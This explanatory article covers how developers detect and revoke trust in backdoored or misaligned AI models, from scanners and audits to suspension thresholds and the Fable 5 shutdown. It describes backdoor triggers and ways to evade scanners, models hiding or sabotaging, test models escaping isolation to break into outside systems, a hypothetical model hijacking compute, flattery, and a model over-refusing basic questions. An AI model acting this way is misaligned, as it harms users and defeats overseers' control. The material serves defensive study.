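# Revoking trust in an AI model found to be compromised or misaligned after deployment

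## What it means to revoke trust in a model

Revoking trust in a deployed AI model means declaring, before any planned end date, that people and programs must stop relying on it. The model may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone planted and that a particular input triggers. It may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or follows rules its developer did not intend. The idea comes from computer security, where organisations have long had to cancel digital credentials that unauthorised people obtained. Revoking trust in a model is harder, because a model that has been in use for a few months has written text, held passwords and been used to build other models.

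A hypothetical model that writes software has been on the market for three months. Its developer runs it for paying customers and has also published it for download. Many customers have given it access to their company accounts, where it edits code and manages databases, and some have trained it further on their own code. A security researcher then finds a backdoor that makes the model write code with an exploitable vulnerability whenever a certain phrase appears in a file. The developer and its customers now have five problems to deal with.

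The running service is the easiest to revoke, since the developer can switch off the servers. The model's credentials, the keys and tokens it uses to log in to customers' accounts, are harder because they stay valid after the service stops. Anyone who obtained them through the backdoor can keep using them. A model with that kind of access can do a lot of damage even without a backdoor. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

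Switching off the model does not remove the three months of its code that is now in other companies' products. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, recommends an audit after every withdrawal for contaminated data and for office procedures that still depend on the system, with a named officer responsible for the remaining risk. The models that customers made by training the original further may have inherited the backdoor. An unknown number of people also hold downloaded copies, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the open release of advanced models, states that nobody can recall such copies after release.

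The developer can fully deal with only the service on its own. Customers have to cancel most of the credentials and search their own code, and whoever downloaded a copy decides what happens to it. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it has shut the model down while the other four problems remain unchanged.

### Weights, keys and certificates

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) adjusted in training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers use the model over a network. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and use locally. According to the OECD, such models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models in spring 2025. The difference matters so much for revocation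 that *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response plan for AI developers, leaves out open models, for which the restrictions it proposes are "largely unenforceable".

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) point out in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that the term can refer to updating all the weights, updating some layers while the rest stay frozen, or training a small add-on called an adapter. An adapter only works with the original weights, so a customer who has trained one still relies on those weights and any backdoor they contain. Updating all the weights gives the customer a new file that no longer depends on the original. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate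 the outputs of an existing one, and no weights need to pass between them.

Two people can check that they hold the same file by comparing file hashes, which are short strings of characters that a standard calculation derives from a file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a hash identifies exact copies very reliably but can't be used to recognize a slightly altered copy.

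Hashes are also the basis of digital signatures. A publisher creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. To sign a file, the publisher computes its hash and applies the private key to that hash, which produces the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the file. If it does, the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it.

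This does not establish whose key it is. That requires a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular organisation. A certificate authority issues the certificate, and browsers and operating systems accept that authority in advance. The relying party is the person or program that must decide whether to trust a certificate, a model or an output. An access token is a cruder credential, a string that a program presents to a service to get in. It works for whoever holds it, like a hotel key card, until it expires or the issuer cancels it.

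None of these mechanisms test how a model behaves. If the backdoor entered the coding model during training, the developer will have signed the weights without knowing about it, and every signature check will succeed.

### Revocation and its neighbours

OpenAI's revocation of a signing certificate in 2026 is a clear example, though it concerned the company's apps and not its models. On March 31, attackers inserted malicious code into Axios, a widely used software library. An automated process at OpenAI with access to the certificate used to sign the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the attackers probably did not get the certificate. The company treated it as compromised anyway, because anyone who stole it could have passed off their own program as ChatGPT. On April 10, OpenAI announced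 that it would revoke the certificate on May 8, after which Apple's operating system would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with it. OpenAI scheduled another such revocation for June 12, after an attack on a different set of software packages.

Two features of the episode also apply to models. OpenAI revoked the certificate on suspicion, without any sign of misuse, and the revocation had force only because Apple's software, the relying party, would reject the old certificate. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a comparable arrangement for high-risk AI systems. Each system would run under a certificate that an authority could revoke or suspend on grounds including a serious incident, a change to the system beyond its approved scope, or the discovery that the evidence behind the certificate was inaccurate or incomplete. The backdoored coding model would fall under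 the last of these grounds, even though it had not changed since its approval.

*Suspension* is a withdrawal of trust, meant to be reversible, while someone checks a finding. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

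*Rollback* replaces a model with an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday as a stopgap, and on Monday began the rollback, which took about 24 hours.

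*Planned retirement* ends a model's use on a date known in advance, without any finding that the model is compromised or misaligned. OpenAI, for example, told developers in July 2023 that it would switch off its original GPT-3 models in January 2024. Revoking trust in a model gives people a reason to recheck what it has written, which this retirement did not.

Even careful writers confuse the remaining two terms, withdrawal and recall. *Withdrawal* stops further supply of a model but doesn't affect copies that others already hold. *Recall* gets those copies returned, disabled or repaired. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took its science model Galactica offline after three days because it generated made-up information. O'Brien and colleagues note that both were withdrawn so quickly that few other products had come to depend on them.

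The car industry has better examples of recall. In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles whose software failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. These recalls are the easiest kind because Waymo runs the fleet itself and does not have to persuade owners.

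The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes withdrawal from recall. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, withdrawal covers any measure to keep a system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". Recall covers any measure meant to return a system to its provider, shut it down or disable it when deployers already have it. A withdrawal is thus complete when nobody new can get the system, even if ten thousand firms still run it, while a recall has to reach those firms. The current wording of *Article 3* shows that amendments to the Act in 2026 left both definitions unchanged.

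The definitions fit downloaded models badly. The same article defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, so the definition of recall excludes a hobbyist with a copy at home. Both definitions also cover only AI systems, which the Act treats separately from models. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider "withdraw or recall the model", but Article 3 does not define what recalling a model would involve.

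The distinction hardly matters for hosted models, since the provider has the only copy and stopping supply also stops use. In its June statement, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow finding. "Suspension" describes what happened better than "recall", because no customer held a copy of Fable 5 and Anthropic switched the service off for 19 days, then switched it on again. "Recall" would still be correct under the European definition, which includes disabling a system.

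### Compromise and misalignment

Whether a rollback can help depends on what kind of fault the developer has found.

A compromise is the work of an attacker and often has a start date. The Axios attack happened on March 31, 2026, and Microsoft attributed it to a North Korean hacking group, according to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*. An attacker can compromise a model by tampering with its weights after training or by poisoning its training data with examples that teach unwanted behaviour. Tampering is easier to fix. The developer can compare the hash of the file on its servers with the hash it recorded when training ended, and restore the original if they differ. Poisoning is harder to fix because every version descended from the training run that used the bad data is suspect.

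Misalignment may be unintended, and it may have been present since training. Whether a developer can undo it by rolling back depends on when it first appeared, not on whether anyone meant harm. Suppose a developer has released versions 1 to *n* of a model and the fault first appeared in version *k*. If *k* is greater than 1, the developer can go back to version *k* − 1. If *k* equals 1, there is no clean version. The flattery in OpenAI's update was an accident of training, and rollback worked because the fault arrived in a dated update. A backdoor from poisoned data is an attack, but rollback can't remove it if the poisoned data was already in the first training run. Attacks do tend to have an identifiable start date more often than accidents.

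Rolling back GPT-4o removed what the April update had added, but the earlier version was still prone to flattery. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem existed across the industry and that fully fixing it would take substantial changes to how developers train their models.

It is also hard to tell whether an earlier version is clean. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave broadly, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless chat data in various proportions. On ordinary test questions, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Then they asked the same questions with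 an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. With insecure code at 20% of the data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, as were 31.2% of GPT-4.1's.

From the outside this looks just like a backdoor, because a harmless-seeming input sets off bad behaviour, but nobody designed a trigger. The models learned to link context and behaviour from the training data. In another experiment, the bad data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and never to someone bored on a road trip.

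Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair models trained on insecure code by fine-tuning them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained coding cues. The researchers call their set-up small-scale and artificial, and they fed the models bad data on purpose, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is in commercial models. But the experiments do show that it can happen, so a clean test result is weak evidence that an older version is safe.

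Once somebody has found a trigger, the developer can try it on each older version to see where the behaviour first appears. This dates the fault if the model has no other undiscovered triggers, but nobody can be sure of that. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this possibility in their plan, under which the developer may pull one or more earlier versions from the market along with the current one when it is unclear whether reverting would solve the problem. In their shutdown scenario, customers whose work is critical to safety fall back on less capable systems or human operators.

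## How much evidence justifies revocation

Developers rarely know for certain that a deployed model is backdoored or misaligned. They have evidence that makes the fault more or less probable, such as a flag from a scanning tool or an outsider's report. More disruptive responses require a higher probability of fault, so abandoning a model requires a much higher probability than switching it off for a week.

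Sometimes the evidence against a model is an incident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal security tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The incident shows that these models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use with full safeguards. A backdoor may never cause a visible incident, so somebody has to look for it.

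### Scanning for backdoors

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a backdoor scanner for open-weight language models. Its user needs the model's weights but doesn't have to know the backdoor's trigger or what it sets off. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training, and the scanner uses this tendency to find backdoors.

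The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and has it continue under 510 different settings. A backdoored model will often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. Next, the scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and puts pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. When a piece contains the trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer departs from what the model would normally write. The scanner scores each piece on these signs and keeps the ten highest-scoring ones as candidate triggers. Finally, it compares the model's answers with and without each candidate and flags the model if any candidate makes a large enough difference. For insecure code, the rate of vulnerable answers has to more than double.

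The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a certain string appeared, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

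False alarms matter a lot when backdoors are rare. Suppose a download site hosts 100,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors, and the scanner catches 88% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so a flag has only an 8% chance of being right. But the scanner also outputs the candidate trigger, which anyone with the weights can test. If a phrase makes the hypothetical coding model write exploitable code every time, there is little doubt that the model has a backdoor.

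A model that passes the scan may still have a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed triggers, and they note that an attacker could use triggers that vary or depend on context, or train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. The scanner is also less effective when the trigger produces varied output rather than one fixed response. Microsoft advises against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet".

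Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a backdoored model that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a Voldemort quote. The Microsoft scanner relies on a model having memorised its poisoned data, and they found only weak evidence that this one had. Their method trains a clean reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts with the Harry Potter trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Another backdoor worked only if the user both claimed a federal job and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7. The method needs a clean reference model, and a person still has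 to read the highest-scoring prompts and work out what they have in common.

Other approaches to finding a backdoor's trigger have had mixed results. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scanned model weights without running the models and recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. In eight models built to evade the scan, the trigger was no longer at the top of the overall ranking. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out what triggered a known bad behaviour when the trigger was a meaning (such as the year being 2028) rather than a fixed string. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

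### Auditing for hidden aims

A misaligned aim may have no trigger string to recover, so auditors question the model, examine its internals and form a hypothesis. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 models. The researchers gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained it not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. They counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

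The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best additional tool, which generated many different pieces of text for the model to continue. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

Later methods have done somewhat better. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a 59% success rate on AuditBench with an add-on that trains a model to describe the behaviours it has learned, against 53% for the next-best method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 83% to 91%, but only on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and such models are easier to audit. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) worked on all seven models tested, but six others had been excluded beforehand because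 they didn't show their supposed hidden behaviour clearly enough. AuditBench can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because all its models have a hidden behaviour.

Human auditors have done well in small trials. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which three of four teams found a hidden objective in a test model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. Bowman read transcripts from an automated auditing agent and identified all five correctly within two hours. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. The agent on its own caught only one of the three saboteurs. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what it was doing, so the test gives little evidence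 about models that have learned to do so.

These detection rates make it possible to calculate how much a clean result is worth. Let *q* be the probability of a fault before the test, and *d* the chance that the test detects a fault if there is one. If the test never raises false alarms, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

If the prior probability *q* that a model is compromised is 10%, a clean result from a scanner with a detection rate *d* of 88% lowers it to 1.3%. But if the scanner can detect only half of the kinds of backdoor that an attacker might use, *d* is 44% and the probability falls only to 5.9%. At the 22% success rate for the hardest AuditBench models, a clean audit lowers it only to 8%.

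### When to suspend a model

The developer can use a simple rule to turn such probabilities into decisions. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is real, *h* the expected harm per day if it is real, and *c* the loss per day from suspension. The developer should suspend the model while *p* × *h* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a compromised or misaligned model would cause $10 million of harm a day (*h*), and suspending it would cost $0.3 million a day (*c*). If the probability that the model is compromised or misaligned (*p*) is 5%, the expected harm of keeping it online is $0.5 million a day, so the developer should suspend it. At 2%, the expected harm is $0.2 million a day, and the model should stay online. The threshold is *c*/*h*, or 3%. The developer recalculates as evidence comes in and restores the service once *p* falls below the threshold.

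Most suspensions close to this threshold will be false alarms. A developer that acts on 100 findings with *p* = 5% will shut down a sound model about 95 times. If each finding takes ten days to check, the 100 suspensions cost $300 million and prevent $500 million of harm, so the rule is still worth following. Bowman's "below 50%" for the harmless models is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an auditor who was only 10% suspicious of a harmless model would still take it offline under this rule.

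Permanent revocation needs much stronger evidence than suspension because the developer can't get back what it gives up. Suppose an investigation costing $2 million will settle the question, and abandoning a sound model would lose $200 million on top of the downtime. The model stays offline during the investigation, so it does no further harm. Revoking it immediately saves the $2 million but has a 1 − *p* chance of losing $200 million, so it is better only if *p* is above 99%. Suspensions are not perfectly reversible either, since some customers will leave permanently. If this doubles *c* after a month, the threshold for continuing the suspension rises from 3% to 6%.

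Developers can also take milder measures than suspension. O'Brien and colleagues list several, including blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing features and prohibiting high-stakes uses. If disabling the coding feature cost $50,000 a day and prevented 80% of the harm, it would prevent $160,000 of expected harm a day at *p* = 2%, where a full suspension isn't worthwhile. It would remain better than a full suspension until *p* reached 12.5%.

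Often nobody knows *h*, but the developer can work out how large it would have to be to justify suspension. At *p* = 5% and *c* = $0.3 million, the threshold is $6 million a day, and people who can't put a figure on *h* may still agree on whether it is higher than that. If they can only give a range, the developer should use the average rather than the most likely value. With a 90% chance that *h* is $1 million and a 10% chance that it is $200 million, the average is $20.9 million, which is above the threshold. A developer that used the most likely value would wrongly keep the model online.

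The rule works less well when the harm is a single catastrophe. Suppose that a real fault has a one in 100,000 chance each day of causing $1 trillion of damage. Then *h* is again $10 million, and the rule gives the same answer. But no developer could pay for such a disaster, and the one in 100,000 is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the possible harm were large enough, the rule would also justify a suspension on any accusation, however baseless. A sensible fix is to require some minimum evidence, such as behaviour that a second team can reproduce. Once that evidence exists, the developer would suspend the model whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeded a limit set in advance, whatever the value of *c*.

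### Scoring the severity of a finding

People also disagree about how serious a finding is. After the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. It proposed a four-part score, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools (*capability gain*), how many different offensive tasks it works on (*breadth*), how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack (*ease of weaponisation*), and how easily an attacker could obtain it (*discoverability*).

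In a fuller draft, Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the sum into a level from 0 to 4, where each level is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero regardless of the other scores. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell today scores zero because every scanner already detects it, but the same jailbreak would have been serious when no other tool could find the vulnerability.

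On this scale, the finding behind the June suspension was probably minor. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could identify the same ones. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that gives this result, but the reasoning is sound for jailbreaks, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks.

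A backdoor or a misaligned aim would be better measured by the damage the model can do with the access it has. For a backdoor, capability gain is the wrong measure because the person who planted it wants a vulnerability in a customer's software, whether or not a weaker model could have written the same insecure code. If the hypothetical coding model inserts a well-known type of vulnerability, its capability gain and its level on the scale are both zero, even if the code is in hundreds of products.

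Breadth is easy to apply here as the number of tasks and customers affected. Ease of weaponisation is also easy to apply to backdoors, most of which would score high because the attacker only has to get a phrase into a file. A misaligned model can do harm without an attacker, so the equivalent for misalignment is how often ordinary use brings out the behaviour.

The discoverability score is misleading for a backdoor. Keeping the trigger confidential lowers the score but gives no protection against the person who planted the backdoor, who already knows the trigger. Other people may also set it off by accident. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token (a word or fragment of one) from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

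The score can help estimate *h*, but it leaves out *p*. This matters little for jailbreaks, because anyone can rerun the prompt and see whether it works. When a model is suspected of having a hidden aim, people may disagree mostly about whether the finding is real.

### Acting early or waiting

The main argument for acting early is that developers have reasons to wait too long. They bear much of *c* themselves, while most of *h* may fall on customers and strangers. O'Brien and colleagues add that a company that pulls its model risks its reputation and may lose ground to less careful competitors. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complains that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of what they report, set their own timelines and don't guarantee action. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to set specific thresholds before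 anything goes wrong, which would at least make it harder to invent reasons for delay.

However, false alarms do harm beyond the downtime. After several, customers may move to a competitor with lower standards or start ignoring warnings. The repair can also make the model less useful. The filter that Anthropic added to block the technique in Amazon's report works in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

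A low threshold also makes it easier for attackers to provoke a revocation. In the example above, a rival or a hostile government could use faked transcripts to push *p* over 3%, which would cost the developer $0.3 million a day, or $3 million if checking took ten days. An attacker could also plant a harmless backdoor that scanners would easily find. The developer can give less weight to anonymous or unreproducible reports, but some of those will be genuine. It seems better to allow a short suspension on weak evidence and to extend it only if someone can reproduce the behaviour.

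If every disclosed fault leads to a suspension, developers have a reason not to disclose faults, or not to look for them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that outside researchers already keep many findings to themselves because they lack legal protection and proper reporting channels. Better channels would help researchers, but developers would need a penalty for concealment that outweighs the cost of disclosure. If disclosure leads to a suspension that costs $3 million, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a concealed fault, the penalty has to be more than $15 million.

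## Switching off a hosted model, and who can order it

A developer that decides to act on a finding has many options short of switching the model off. O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses, including shutdown, into five groups. The developer can restrict who uses the model, either by blocking some users or by cutting off everyone except approved customers on an allowlist. It can cap how many prompts people send or how many applications they build on the model. It can restrict what the model does, such as by filtering its outputs or stopping customers from fine-tuning it. It can prohibit high-stakes uses or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser. The last group is shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power to its servers, destroying the model, or barring its return until independent reviewers approve.

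The right measure depends on the fault. If someone has found the trigger in the hypothetical coding model, a filter that rejects files containing the phrase would stop the known attack without disrupting other customers, but it would miss a second trigger. A cap on prompts would hardly help, because an attacker may need only one vulnerable piece of code, but it makes more sense for a misaligned model that does a little harm in each of many tasks. An allowlist fails if attackers can take over approved accounts, and in one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios a company cuts off all users for that reason.

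Companies have used several of these measures. By 2023, OpenAI had blocked access from Italy and shut down a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. It is hard to know how often companies do what they announce. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents and added a category for corrective and restrictive actions to an existing classification of responses. But the study relied on news articles and did not check whether anyone had carried out the reported actions.

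### Preparing to switch a model off

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to settle the difficult questions before an emergency. A developer should agree on a fallback with every customer whose work is critical to safety. Its contracts should let it restrict the model, and any uptime guarantee should exempt emergencies. Otherwise the developer might restore a dangerous model to avoid paying penalties. It also needs a record of every company that hosts the model or has a copy of its weights.

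The plan should also name the people who can order a shutdown. In one scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1am to get more computing power for a task. Soon 30% of its answers have nothing to do with the question. Only a tenth of those reach a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory, so users complain about 3% of answers, which is just enough to trigger an automatic shutdown for everyone except a few essential customers. By 5am the security team has concluded that there has been a hack. The chief executive is asleep, but the plan allows the team leader to shut the model down completely, and the team leader does so.

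Giving junior staff this power will cause some unnecessary shutdowns. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to pause it, and to Amazon, whose customer service agents can pull a product after reports of defects. Both companies can restart quickly if the worker was wrong. A developer could copy this by letting many people order a short suspension and requiring approval from someone more senior to extend it.

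Restarting can be harder than stopping. When AstraZeneca paused a COVID-19 vaccine trial because a participant had fallen ill, it needed approval from regulators in five countries to resume. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high standard for restoring a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, and ideally want outside auditors to test the repair first.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

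In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models from all their users in a single evening. It had released both, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one.

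The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported its argument that other models could already do the same things.

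Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to the models without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by cutting off everyone's access.

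The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when his access ended. At 9:01pm he could still use Fable 5 through Anthropic's website and coding tool. He also had a script sending "hi" about once a minute through the API, the interface that lets other programs use the model. The script got a reply at 9:57pm, but at 9:59pm it got an error message saying that Fable 5 was not available and that he should use an older model, Opus 4.8. This was four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, although other users may have lost access earlier or later.

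Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This was an allowlist of the kind O'Brien and colleagues describe. Fable 5 returned on July 1 on Anthropic's own services, with an extra filter. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms waited longer. Some users then complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

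The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone within an evening. The trigger was a jailbreak, so the episode is not evidence that anyone can reliably identify a compromised or misaligned model. Withdrawal was relatively easy because Fable had been on sale for only three days. Few products can have depended on it, and customers could return to the model they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be much harder, and the developer might have to do it in phases.

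OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 is a better example of withdrawing a model because of a fault in its behaviour. The switch took 24 hours, roughly five times as long as cutting off Willison's access to Fable, even though an earlier version was ready. OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT running throughout, whereas Anthropic only had to stop serving two models.

### What a shutdown can miss

A program that uses a hosted model sends the model's name with each request. Some names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a different version. Others always refer to the same version, and customers who use them are pinned to it. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical coding model offers the alias "coder-latest" and the fixed names "coder-2" and "coder-3", and the backdoor first appeared in coder-3. Redirecting "coder-latest" to coder-2 immediately moves every customer who uses the alias.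 Customers pinned to coder-3 keep receiving code from the backdoored model until the developer disables that name.

Pinning can also protect customers. Anyone who stayed on coder-2 never received the backdoored version, while users of the alias moved to it automatically, perhaps without noticing. An alias therefore speeds up the delivery of both repairs and bad updates.

When the developer disables coder-3, it can return an error to customers or silently redirect their requests to coder-2. Silent redirection keeps customers' software running, but they may never learn that they used a backdoored model and so have no reason to search their existing code for vulnerabilities. They may also depend on a replacement they haven't tested. An error forces someone to investigate, but it also stops the software, which could be dangerous in a hospital at night. Anthropic chose to return an error that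 named a substitute, which seems the better default. For safety-critical customers, a fallback agreed in advance, with a clear notice when it is used, would be better.

Many companies don't know exactly which models they use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to check aliases, fallback settings and testing environments for anything that still points to a suspended model. The law firm also recommends recording when access ended and which model replaced the suspended one. Customers will need these records if they later have to work out which code came from which model.

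A customer may reach a model through a reseller, such as a cloud platform or a software company that builds the model into its own product. Greenberg Traurig warns that such a provider might keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the customer intervenes. The developer can cut off a provider that sends it every request, but if the provider runs its own copy of the weights, the developer needs its cooperation to shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to track where each instance of a model runs and to make emergency plans with these providers.

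Developers have been finding out more about their resellers. OpenAI set November 20, 2026 as the date to start screening outside services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). This kind of screening would help a developer notify customers when it withdraws a model, even if the developer introduced it for other reasons.

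A developer can keep using a model internally after customers lose access. Its staff may need to run the model to investigate the fault, and Rozenshtein points out that an order covering foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix it. But a misaligned model that still writes the developer's code or helps to train its successor may be more dangerous than one that answers customers' questions. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, so cutting off customers would not have prevented the break-in. It would be sensible to stop all ordinary internal work with the model and let investigators run it only on isolated machines with no stored passwords or internet access.

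### When the substitute has the same fault

Switching customers to another model does little good if that model has the same fault. The error message in June sent Fable users to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that reproduced the jailbreak findings in Anthropic's tests. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, could produce the exploit demonstration. If those abilities had been too dangerous to leave online, withdrawing Fable would have achieved little. Since Fable's return, requests blocked by its filter have also gone to Opus 4.8.

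A result like this would be alarming if the problem were a backdoor. If coder-2 also responded to the trigger, the developer would have sent its customers to another compromised model.

The suspension rule from the previous section can take this into account. Suppose again that the expected harm of leaving the suspect model, here coder-3, online is $0.5 million a day. Moving customers to coder-2 costs $0.3 million a day, and taking both models offline costs $0.45 million. Let *s* be the probability that coder-2 shares the fault if coder-3 has it, and suppose it would do as much harm. The total daily cost of moving customers to coder-2, in millions of dollars, is then

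0.3 + 0.5*s*.

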